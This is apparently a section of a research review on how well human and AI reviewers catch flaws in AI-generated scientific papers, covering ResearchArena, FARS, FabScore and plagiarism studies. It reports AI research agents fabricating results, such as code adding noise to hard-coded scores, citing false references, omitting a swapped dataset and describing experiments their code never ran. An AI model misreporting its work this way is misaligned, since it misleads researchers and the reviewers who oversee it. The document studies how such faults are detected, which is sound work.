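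The 51% needs careful interpretation because the researchers planted the data leakage and misuse of metrics, which were rare or absent in the systems' own output. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. If they left the manuscript unchanged, nothing in it could have revealed the leak, and a judge with only the manuscript could do no better than chance. This fairly represents a well-hidden leak, but a natural one sometimes leaves a trace in the paper, such as a perfect score. The result for post-hoc selection is more informative because the systems do this on their own. Access to the logs and code doubled the detection rate for it and left the false-alarm rate almost unchanged.

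The design also can't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code, because the judge got both or neither. The judge also knew which fault to look for, which a reviewer usually doesn't.

Even 74% accuracy is too low to act on without a further check. Suppose one project in ten has a certain fault, and the judge finds 78% of the faulty ones but wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, it will flag 78 faulty ones and 270 sound ones, so only about 22% of the flagged projects will have the fault. Half of the projects in the test were faulty, so its results don't show this problem.

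### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are useful because nobody disputes that they are errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes another test of this kind, adds that a reviewer with web access can't look up a newly invented error. But the reviewer could look up the original paper and compare the two versions.

The bigger problem is that whoever plants an error in a finished paper usually leaves the rest unchanged, which can give the error away. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145 planted errors, many of this sort. In one example, a sentence saying that the training and test data don't overlap becomes "we train and evaluate on the same split", while the setup section still describes separate ones, a contradiction any attentive reader could notice. Sakana AI's training and test data also overlapped, but nothing in the paper's text revealed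 it. Errors like that one probably explain much of the gap between the 70–80% of planted errors that the best models find and the 13.8% of contradicted claims that the AI reviewers at Agents4Science questioned, although those reviewers were also older models.

Deleting passages may better imitate what AI systems do. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were omissions. He had removed from one paper the details of its pre-registration, the plan that researchers file before collecting data, and the statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the psychologists picked their results afterwards, but no AI reviewer pointed out that they were missing. Agent Laboratory's failure to mention that it had swapped its dataset is also an omission, and when a paper otherwise reads normally, a reviewer has to think to ask about what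 was left out.

An overall detection rate also depends on the mix of errors, which the test's designers choose. GPT-5.5, with the detailed prompt, found 18% of the astrophysics citation errors and about 76% of the others. The set has roughly equal numbers of all four types, so the reviewer found 61% overall. If half the errors had been citation errors, it would have found 47%. Nobody knows the natural mix. Litvak considers estimating it from the reviews: if reviewers catch a tenth of the errors of some type, the estimate would be ten times the number they report. But this fails for types that reviewers never catch, and he found some.

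Collections of natural errors are also biased. Every error in SPOT got past peer review and was found later, so the collection leaves out errors that reviewers catch before publication, which are presumably easier to find, and errors that nobody has noticed.

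## What reviewers find when they can inspect code and logs

Most tests with planted errors gave reviewers only a finished manuscript. Two studies from 2026 also gave reviewers the code, logs and results behind AI-generated papers. The reviewers were AI systems in one study and people in the other. Both groups gave low scores and found papers that did not match their code. But neither study had the same reviewers judge the same papers without these materials, so it is hard to separate the effect of having them from the effects of other differences between the studies and the earlier tests.

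### ResearchArena's 117 papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents carry out whole research projects with only brief written guidelines, in a set-up called ResearchArena. The agents were Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, from compilers to computer vision, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

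Every paper then went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an online AI tool, read only the manuscript and gave a score from 0 to 10, calibrated to ICLR's scale. Next, all three coding agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its files. They had to compare the paper's numbers with the saved results, check that the code did what the paper described, and look up the references online. Finally, two of the researchers went through each paper, its artifacts and the AI reviews together, judging only integrity, not novelty.

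| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Mean score, with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Change | −0.85 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Papers that don't match their artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the Stanford tool on 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. Their average score, weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate, was 5.42, almost the same as Claude Code's 5.45.

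That is weak evidence of parity with human researchers, because the tool hardly distinguishes good human papers from bad ones. It gave the accepted papers 5.59 on average and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while ICLR's own reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. Claude Code's average comes from 39 papers and has a standard error of about 0.11, so it is about as consistent with the average for rejected papers as with the average for accepted ones.

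The tool's written verdicts were less favourable. Zhang and colleagues classified every review as recommending acceptance or rejection. The tool recommended accepting 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, but only 41% of Claude Code's. By this measure, Claude Code's papers did worse than rejected human papers before anyone inspected their code.

### How much of the fall comes from the artifacts

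Scores fell once reviewers could see the artifacts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the Stanford tool rewards good presentation without checking the experiments. But the reviewers, their instructions and the scoring scale all changed at the same time, and any of these could have lowered the scores.

The choice of reviewers made the largest visible difference. This table shows the average score each one gave to each agent's papers.

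| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford tool, text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Claude Code, with artifacts | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex, with artifacts | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code, with artifacts | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

If Kimi Code had been the only artifact-aware reviewer, every agent's score would have risen by about 0.75 points. With Codex alone, the scores would have fallen by 1 to 2.5 points. All three reviewers had the same files, so the average fall of about 0.7 points depends heavily on which reviewers were on the panel.

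Kimi Code also scored the three agents almost exactly as far apart as the text-only tool did, even though 77% of its own papers had mismatches, compared with 5% of Codex's. Whatever it found in the files seems to have had little effect on its scores.

The scoring form alone could lower the artifact-aware reviewers' average score. The Stanford tool can give a paper 5.4, but these reviewers could give only even numbers. Their instructions defined 6 as marginal and 4 as below the threshold, so a paper just short of marginal had to get a 4. The instructions also included two checks that don't require artifacts. Reviewers had to search online at least five times for similar work, and false references were grounds for automatic rejection.

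Only the Stanford tool scored the human papers, so they have no artifact-aware scores to compare. People's code has bugs too. If the ICLR papers had also lost 0.85 points in an artifact-aware review, Claude Code's papers would still be level with them.

Some of the fall probably comes from the artifacts. A stricter form should lower every agent's scores by a similar amount, but scores for Codex's papers, which had by far the fewest mismatches, fell only half as far as the others. However, scores for Kimi Code's papers fell no further than those for Claude Code's, despite more than twice the mismatch rate. The best evidence is a Kimi Code paper on privacy in compressed models, which scored 5.30 on the text alone, the agent's highest score. All three artifact-aware reviewers, including the lenient Kimi Code, gave it a 0, the score for work that is trivial, wrong or fabricated. Zhang and colleagues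 don't discuss this paper, but a change of scale can't explain a drop from 5.30 to 0.

Experiments in eight of the 13 areas, including computer vision, needed a graphics processor (GPU), while the rest ran on an ordinary processor. Codex's scores fell by 0.66 in the GPU areas and by only 0.02 in the others. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPU papers look more polished but their experiments go wrong more often. Their own inspection of Codex's papers suggests otherwise, since they found departures from the experimental plan in 13% of the GPU papers and 33% of the rest, and too few experiments at about the same rate in both.

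The earlier test with four hidden faults gave one AI judge the same form with and without the artifacts, so it is better evidence of what access adds than ResearchArena's scores are.

### Access without use

Reviewers who have the files may not act on what is in them. One of Claude Code's papers, on how a compiler's optimisation steps interact, claimed tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the artifacts support only 20. Zhang and colleagues use this paper to argue for artifact-aware review, since the problem was hard to spot from the text alone.

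The three artifact-aware reviewers nevertheless gave that paper an average of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. The scores were all even numbers, so at least one of the three must have been 6 or higher. The reviewers' instructions listed such mismatches as grounds for automatic rejection, which required a score below 6. So at least one reviewer either missed the mismatch or noticed it and let it pass.

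The mismatch rates in the table come from the researchers' own inspection. They counted a mismatch when a reported number disagreed with the saved results or logs, or when the paper described a setting or component that the code did not have. In one of Kimi Code's papers, the code generated the results by adding random variation to hard-coded benchmark scores. Kimi Code spent about four hours per paper on average, compared with 13 for Claude Code.

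Codex's 5% is two papers out of 39, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Codex also planned fewer than half as many experiments per paper as Kimi Code and often presented its work as a pilot study, so it made fewer claims that could be wrong. But 41% of its papers had too few experiments to support much of a conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues counted real works cited with the wrong details as false references, so 72% is not the share of Kimi Code's papers that cite something non-existent. The two researchers had read the AI reviews before they judged each paper, so their findings are not an independent check on the AI reviewers.

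### Human reviewers with full access

*FARS* describes a research system from the company Analemma that wrote 166 papers on AI and machine learning in a public run of 417 hours. Its developers kept the weak papers along with the good ones. They then advertised for volunteer reviewers, received 583 applications and selected 88 people, all with reviewing experience. Of these, 55 submitted at least one review, giving 282 valid reviews of 140 papers.

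The reviewers had access to all the artifacts and a form modelled on ICLR's, with even-numbered scores from 0 to 10 and 6 as the acceptance threshold. Its instructions were not to penalise a paper for being short or for reporting a negative result. Each reviewer also had to complete an integrity audit, checking the paper's claims against its artifacts for eight types of problem.

The panel was not independent, since Analemma recruited the reviewers and wrote the rules, the reviewers chose which papers to review, and two of the named reviewers are also developers of the system. Reviewers reported using a language model in 74.5% of the reviews, mostly to polish the writing or summarise.

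The average rating was still only 3.17. Reviewers gave the acceptance mark of 6 in 17.7% of reviews and never gave a higher score. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had a single reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two got a 6 from every reviewer.

The Stanford tool gave the FARS papers an average of 5.00, much higher than the human average per paper of 3.23. The tool's scores are not generally so far above human scores. On Zhang and colleagues' ICLR papers, weighting the human reviewers' scores by the acceptance rate gives about 5.5, close to the tool's 5.42. Something about the FARS papers or their reviews therefore produced the 1.8-point gap. Access to the artifacts may explain part of it, but the FARS reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they used a different form from ICLR's 2025 reviewers.

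In 92.9% of the reviews, the reviewers criticised the experiments, most often for using too few datasets or for results that might not hold in other settings. Every review that gave a score of 6 included such criticism. A careful reader could have made most of these criticisms from the manuscript alone.

The developers had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the integrity problems that reviewers described. Reviewers could list a problem only as an ordinary weakness, or they could also flag the paper for an integrity violation.

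| Problem | Reviews that mention it | Of those, reviews with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or biased experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Vague or evasive writing and reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| False citations | 16 | 13 |
| Errors in mathematics or logic | 7 | 3 |
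| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

Only the fourth and fifth rows consist mainly of code errors, the kind that reviewers can't normally see. These rows cover 43 of the 282 reviews (15%) if no review mentions both, and fewer otherwise.

Most reviews that mention the worst of these problems also carry a flag, which shows that reviewers who noticed such a problem usually treated it as serious. The developers conclude from this that reviewers reliably caught these problems, but the flags don't show how often reviewers noticed them. Nobody planted errors or separately audited the same papers to find out.

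### Why highly rated papers had fewer flags

Reviewers flagged an integrity violation in 47 reviews, covering 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). The flags were concentrated in reviews with low ratings. The numbers of flagged reviews below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Rating | Reviews | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 27 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 9 | 10.2% |
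| 6 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |

The developers take this to mean that violations are concentrated in the system's weakest papers. That is plausible, because when an experiment fails, the system has little to report and may write a thin paper, invent a result, or both.

Reviewers may also search less hard once they like a paper. In the trial with the fake migraine study, reviewers who recommended acceptance had found less than half as many major errors as those who recommended rejection. They had all read the same manuscript, so differences in quality can't explain that result. The FARS reviewers were also less sure of their favourable judgements. Their confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they gave a 0 and 3.46 when they gave a 6.

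The flag may also cause the low rating. A reviewer who discovers that a table is invented is unlikely to give the paper a 6. Flags would then be concentrated among low-rated papers even if invented results were equally common in well-written and badly written papers, and the papers rated 6 would include some with problems that reviewers had missed.

The ratings can't separate these explanations, because the same person rated the paper and audited it. Comparing reviewers of the same paper gives some evidence. The 47 flags fell on 39 papers, so at most eight papers had a flag from more than one reviewer. If papers with a single reviewer were flagged at the average rate, then about 31 of the flagged papers had two or three reviewers, and in at least 23 of those, only one reviewer raised a flag even though the others had the same files. Some of those flags may have been false alarms or differences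 over what counts as a violation, but many of the reviewers who raised no flag probably missed a real problem.

One paper, about speeding up language models by limiting how much text they attend to, got ratings of 6, 6 and 4. Only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about the artifacts, so at least one of the two who gave it a 6 had access to the same material and raised none. The developers later chose this paper as one of three to post as preprints, after their own brief integrity check left its results unchanged.

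So the 2.0% is the share of favourable reviews that reported a violation, and the share of favourably reviewed papers that contain one is probably higher. It also comes from a single review out of 50, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The difference between the two ends of the table is still large, and good papers may well have fewer violations on average. Someone who hadn't rated the papers would have to audit those that got a 6 to measure how many fewer.

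### FabScore's lower figure

Chen and colleagues also ran FabScore on 30 FARS papers. It found fabrications in three of the papers (10%) and in 0.4% of their 1,352 claims. It confirmed 97.9% of the claims, by far the best result of any source in the study.

The reviewers' 27.9% and FabScore's 10% measure different things. FabScore checks only figures and numerical results, while the human audit also covered citations, biased experiments, errors in proofs and false claims of novelty. When no file supported a result, the reviewers counted it as a possible violation, while FabScore labels such results unverifiable.

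A fairer comparison would count only the reviews that mention fabricated results or a mismatch between methods and code, since these flags are closest to FabScore's definition. There are between 20 and 36 such reviews, depending on how many mention both problems. Because some papers were flagged more than once, these reviews cover between 12 and 36 papers, or 9–26% of the 140. FabScore's 10% is within that range, so the two audits' rates may differ very little. With only 30 papers, FabScore's figure could easily have been 4% or 25%. FabScore also misses some fabrications.

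The share of confirmed claims is high partly because FARS traces a paper's numbers back to the saved results before finishing it, which is much the same check that FabScore makes. The experiments can still be poor. Reviewers criticised the experiments in nearly every review of papers from a system whose numbers almost always matched its code.

### Experts told to look for copied ideas

Reviewers' findings also depend on what they are looking for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The 50 documents were 40 research proposals and ten full papers by the original AI Scientist. Of the proposals, 36 were newly generated and four were published examples from an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which experts rated AI-written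 proposals as more novel than human ones.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied to ask whether they agreed.

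Those authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes the cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. Three of the ten full papers were among the confirmed cases.

One of Si's published examples was a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper step by step, but in different words. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar a model's answers are to one another, became a "resonance graph". Gupta and Pruthi think the reviewers in Si's study missed the match because their job was to rate novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

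Instructions like these can also produce false alarms. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied thought the expert had exaggerated the similarity and lowered the score by two points or more. Confirmation from such researchers helps, but people asked whether someone copied their work may not be neutral either. More importantly, the experts never applied the same suspicion to proposals by people. Human researchers also reinvent and borrow methods, so the 24% doesn't show that AI systems do it more often.

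Reviewers can do all of this without access to code, but they need the right earlier paper, and finding it is the hard part. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 existing papers and tested whether language models could spot the copying. Given both documents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, GPT-4o recognised 69% and Claude 51%. Turnitin, a widely used commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies it was tested on.

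The integrity audit in the FARS study also covered false claims of novelty, but only five of the 282 reviews mention any. FARS may copy less than the systems Gupta and Pruthi studied. But its reviewers had seven other types of problem to check, and they were not told to presume that a source existed.

AI reviewers told to run searches can still be generous to work that overlaps with earlier research. In ResearchArena, Claude Code wrote a paper on how data-cleaning steps affect each other. Zhang and colleagues found it very similar to earlier work called ShapleyPipe, which the paper neither cited nor compared itself with. The three artifact-aware reviewers, each told to run at least five searches, gave the paper an average score of 5.33.

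### Experts who had studied the same question

An expert who has spent months on a question can tell what a paper on it has left out without having to search. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes "shadow evaluations," in which researchers gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished human paper and asked people who had written that paper to review the result. They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.

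David Africa gave one of the agent's two papers 2 out of 6, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. He found its choices of experiment "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had made them after seeing results. Viet Nguyen gave the other paper 1 out of 6, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. In that paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both reviewers had trouble working out from the text what the agent had done and found.

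The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Either could have made them harsher. The study also can't show that their deep expertise was necessary. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review, and an ordinary reviewer might well have raised the same objections.

AI reviewers raised many of these objections. While working, the agent sent its drafts to outside tools and to a second copy of the model, which saw only the PDF and a review form. The second copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. In its last review of the data paper, it objected that failing with six hand-designed measures doesn't prove that no measure would work, which is essentially Nguyen's point. But it listed such fundamental objections beside many small ones, and the agent treated them all as equally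 important, adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of changing the experiments. The Stanford tool recommended accepting early drafts of both papers, and the agent cited these recommendations in its final reports.

Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. The constant rejections therefore don't show that the second copy can recognise a good paper.

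The researchers also read all the code the agent had saved and its raw exchanges with the model. They found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data. It had dropped its more ambitious initial claims when the results didn't support them, and it supplied code for reproducing the numbers in its papers. Checking either paper against its code and logs would have found little to flag, because the faults were in the agent's choice of experiments and the conclusions it drew from them.

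## Why fluent, well-formatted papers pass

Most AI-generated papers don't pass review. Agents4Science accepted 48 of the 253 it reviewed, and the workshop's reviewers rejected two of Sakana AI's three papers. But some did well with reviewers even though their experiments didn't support their claims. There are at least five plausible explanations for this. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions and remedies.

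| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The decisive evidence is outside the manuscript | Reviewers miss errors that leave no trace in the text, however hard they look |
| Polish no longer indicates careful work | Reviewers who go by polish are wrong more often than they used to be |
| Easy reading sways judgement | The same research gets higher scores when it is easier to read |
| Reviewers trust authors and have little time | Reviewers with more time or more suspicion find more errors in the same paper |
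| Candid, modest papers earn credit | Reviewers forgive weak experiments when a paper admits to a failure |

### The evidence is outside the manuscript

A score that an AI system typed into a script looks the same in a table as one from an experiment. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers most often missed the errors that left no trace in the text, and the AI judge that looked for four known faults did no better than chance until it had the logs and code.

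A badly written paper can hide a typed-in score as well as a fluent one can, so this explanation doesn't depend on good writing. Fluency could still help a flawed paper by removing clues. In Sakana AI's two rejected papers, some of the passages that reviewers found unclear described experiments the system had not run. If those passages had been clearer, the reviewers might not have objected to them.

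However, reviewers also miss errors they could have found without seeing the code. The reviewers of Sakana AI's successful paper don't seem to have noticed that its text contradicted a plot in the appendix. Most reviewers of the fake migraine study didn't notice that its results didn't support its conclusions.

### Polish as a sign of care

Writing a clear, well-formatted paper used to take weeks, and people who put in that effort had probably taken some care with their experiments too. Language models have made such papers much faster to write without making the experiments any more careful.

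Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In an invented example, half of all papers are sound, and 80% of the sound ones are polished, compared with 20% of the unsound ones. The chance that a polished paper is sound is then:

P(sound | polished) = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%

Now suppose that language models raise the two rates to 95% and 90%:

P(sound | polished) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 51%

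A polished paper is now barely more likely to be sound than one picked at random.

| Per 1,000 papers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and sound | 400 | 475 |
| Polished but unsound | 100 | 450 |
| Chance that a polished paper is sound | 80% | 51% |
| Chance that an unpolished paper is sound | 20% | 33% |

A reviewer who still trusts polish as much as before will let through more than four times as many unsound papers. Poor presentation is still a warning sign, but only 75 papers in 1,000 are now poorly presented. If easier writing also brings in more weak submissions, so that only 30% of papers are sound, the chance that a polished paper is sound falls to 31%.

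In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They used word frequencies in the abstracts to identify papers that had probably been written with the help of a language model. The model may have helped only with the wording, so most of these AI-assisted papers are not AI-generated in the sense used here. They then checked which papers posted since 2023 had been published in a journal or conference by June 2024.

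Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. This goes further than the invented example, in which polish becomes almost uninformative but never counts against a paper. One possible reason is that complex writing is a sign that a model wrote more of the text, and authors with weaker work may leave more of the writing to the model.

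Kusumegi and colleagues measured a paper's merit by the outcome of peer review. If complex writing had fooled reviewers, the AI-assisted papers that used it should have done better, but they did worse. So the study is fairly good evidence that complex writing has become a worse signal of merit, and some evidence that reviewers weren't relying on it.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) also found that human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers lower. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviewers who showed no sign of using AI gave these papers an average of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. They also scored the presentation of these papers lower, at 2.30 out of 4 compared with 2.61.

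Neither study provides much evidence about the most fluent papers, because authors who edit a model's text carefully can avoid detection. Sharma and colleagues flagged only 3.3% of papers as AI-assisted in the latest ICLR they examined. Those probably include the clumsiest uses of AI, while the best-disguised papers count as human.

Kusumegi and colleagues also measured complexity by word and sentence length, which is not the same as good writing, because a complex paper can be hard to read.

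### Easy reading

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take in information. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people judged whether statements were true. Some statements were in black on white, and others were in yellow on white, which is harder to read. People judged the yellow statements to be true about half the time and the black ones more often, whether or not they were true. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists 30 experiments on the subject, including one in which people judged sayings to be more accurate when they rhymed.

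According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the most common explanation is that people learn from experience that information they can process easily tends to be true. As in the argument about polish, people rely on a cue that used to work. But a reviewer who infers care from polish can stop making that inference, while someone swayed by easy reading may not know it is happening.

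Some kinds of fluency have a better replication record than others. Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, and a 1977 experiment found that people rated repeated statements as more valid. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cites five replications from the next twelve years, but notes that most such studies don't test whether repetition affects judgements of truth in particular or raises ratings of every kind. There is much less research on easy-to-read text, as *Processing of veracity cues* acknowledges.

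Fluency effects also depend on what people believe. In one experiment in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, participants predicted how well they would remember words in large and small print. Those who believed that easy words are more memorable gave the large words higher ratings, but those who believed the opposite did not. People may also discount how easy something is to process when they see another cause for that ease, according to *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022). A reviewer who knows that a language model wrote a paper has an obvious explanation for its fluency.

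*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) describes an experiment closer to peer review than the studies of fonts and rhymes. Two professional editors improved each of 30 papers by economics PhD students, mainly the title, abstract and introduction. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, without knowing that any had been edited. No one saw both versions of the same paper.

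The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale, or 0.2 standard deviations, and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. An effect of this size could get a borderline paper accepted, but not a bad one.

Preferring the better-written papers may also have been reasonable rather than biased. The median economist spent four and a half minutes on each paper, and the editors had rearranged introductions and made sure that abstracts stated the question, the method and the findings. In that time, a reader would learn more about the research from the edited version, and might reasonably think better of it. The only earlier experiment of this kind, by Armstrong in 1980, found the opposite, with experts rating management papers lower when the writing was better. But Armstrong used four papers and altered only their conclusions, so Feld and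 colleagues' result deserves more weight.

The editors' guidelines called for simple, familiar words, which would lower a paper's complexity on Kusumegi and colleagues' measure. So the two studies don't contradict each other, and reviewers may both reward clear writing and mark down long words in AI-generated text.

### Trust and time

Peer review normally assumes that authors ran the experiments they describe, and reviewers rarely have time to check.

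Suspicion seems to help when reviewers know what to look for. Gupta and Pruthi told experts to presume plagiarism, and the experts found a copied method that reviewers in an earlier study had missed. The same may be true of AI reviewers, since Claude Code found more planted errors when it had detailed instructions.

A general warning seems to help less. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the planted errors even though they knew they were in a study, and the FARS reviewers, who were told not to assume good faith, seldom agreed on which papers to flag.

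None of these studies varied how much time reviewers had, so the explanation's claim about time is untested. A reviewer with ten hours would plausibly find more problems than a reviewer with two. But reviewers run out of time partly because checking code takes so long, so it is hard to separate a lack of time from a lack of evidence in the manuscript.

### Credit for candour

Sakana AI submitted its papers to a workshop that invited negative results. Reviewers may be less suspicious of such papers because authors have little reason to exaggerate a failure. But a broken experiment can produce a negative result as easily as a wrong hypothesis can, and the experiment in the Sakana AI paper that passed review could not have detected a benefit.

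AI reviewers seem to give papers credit for candour. Zhang and colleagues noticed that both the text-only tool and the reviewers with access to the artifacts praised papers for being honest about negative results. They think human reviewers would not count this as a strength, but they didn't test that.

Human reviewers sometimes reward negative results. In *FARS*, 18.1% of the reviews praised a paper's detailed analysis of its errors or failures. Reviewers gave one paper with a negative result two 6s and a 4, among the better ratings in the study, and praised it for testing a falsifiable claim. However, they had instructions to treat a well-tested failure as a full contribution, so this shows that reviewers will reward negative results when instructed to, as they also are at a workshop on negative results.

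Candour alone isn't enough, since two of Sakana AI's papers failed at the same workshop. Modest claims didn't win the highest scores in ResearchArena either. Codex wrote mostly small empirical studies with no theorems, and 28% of its papers had questions for titles. The text-only tool scored Codex's papers lower than Claude Code's more ambitious ones.

### AI reviewers and machine-written text

AI reviewers need separate treatment, because results about people's reading or workload don't carry over to them. People often suspect that AI reviewers flatter authors and favour machine-written text.

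AI reviewers are often generous. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that AI reviews gave higher scores for soundness, presentation and contribution than human reviews of the same papers, even when both made the same overall recommendation. But this generosity varies a lot between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people. Models also differed at Agents4Science, where Gemini gave extravagant praise and GPT-5 gave low scores.

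Some AI reviewers are harsher than people. The developers of FARS ran the Stanford tool on the three papers released with The AI Scientist-v2, presumably its workshop submissions, and the papers' average score was 2.40. The workshop's human reviewers had given the three submissions an average of about 4.7. The same model can be generous in one role and strict in another. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews, and it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. When they asked it to accept or reject 230 papers based on existing reviews, it accepted 44, while the conference had accepted 107.

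*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. As a check, people compared 15 pairs of papers on which the AI scores differed most. They preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. These percentages would fit 30 judgements split 17 to 10 with three ties, which could easily happen by chance. The AI scores were also most likely to be wrong on these pairs, because they were chosen for their large score gaps.

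Sharma and colleagues found that what looked like the same favouritism in real reviews seemed to come mostly from leniency towards weak papers. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. But reviewers who used AI were lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers who did and didn't use AI, the extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 points to about 0.1, which could be chance.

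A reviewer that can't tell good papers from bad will seem to favour whichever group is worse, and GPT-4o's reviews of ICLR 2025 papers show how this can happen. Human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers an average score of 4.15 and the rest 5.12. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would therefore score AI-assisted papers 2.35 points above the human average and the rest 1.38 points above. GPT-4o's actual scores were 2.25 and 1.62 points above.

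These results mostly concern AI-assisted papers and older models, so a current model might still prefer papers written entirely by AI. ResearchArena provides some evidence against such a preference, since the Stanford tool recommended accepting fewer of Claude Code's papers than of the human papers ICLR had rejected.

*Confident wording.* There is better evidence that AI reviewers respond to style. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, changing the style while trying to keep the content the same. One pair of versions differed in how confident the wording was, and another in how closely the English resembled a native speaker's. Six AI reviewers scored each version separately.

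Native-like English made almost no difference, but confident wording helped. The confident version of a paper got the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious version, depending on the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

The effect seems to be mostly a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions hedged unusually heavily, with 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Writing "may improve" instead of "improves" changes the claim a little, so part of the penalty could be reasonable. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that the content had stayed much the same, but the cautious versions did worst on that check.

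This complicates the idea that modesty helps a paper. An AI reviewer may reward a paper for admitting that its method failed and still mark it down for sounding unsure. An author would do best with a modest claim in confident language, which describes Sakana AI's successful paper fairly well.

### What the FARS reviewers rewarded

Reviewers' presentation scores correlated only moderately with their overall ratings in the FARS reviews. If good presentation got papers through, the correlation should have been stronger.

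| Score | Mean (out of 4) | Correlation with overall rating | Share of variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2.00 | 0.74 | 55% |
| Soundness | 2.15 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Presentation | 2.46 | 0.45 | 20% |

Presentation was the papers' strongest point, but it predicted their ratings least. Reviewers praised the writing in 40% of reviews that gave a 0 or 2 and 36% of those that gave a 6. Praise for novelty rose from 22% to 54% between the same groups. Most of the papers fell short of the acceptance mark despite their decent presentation.

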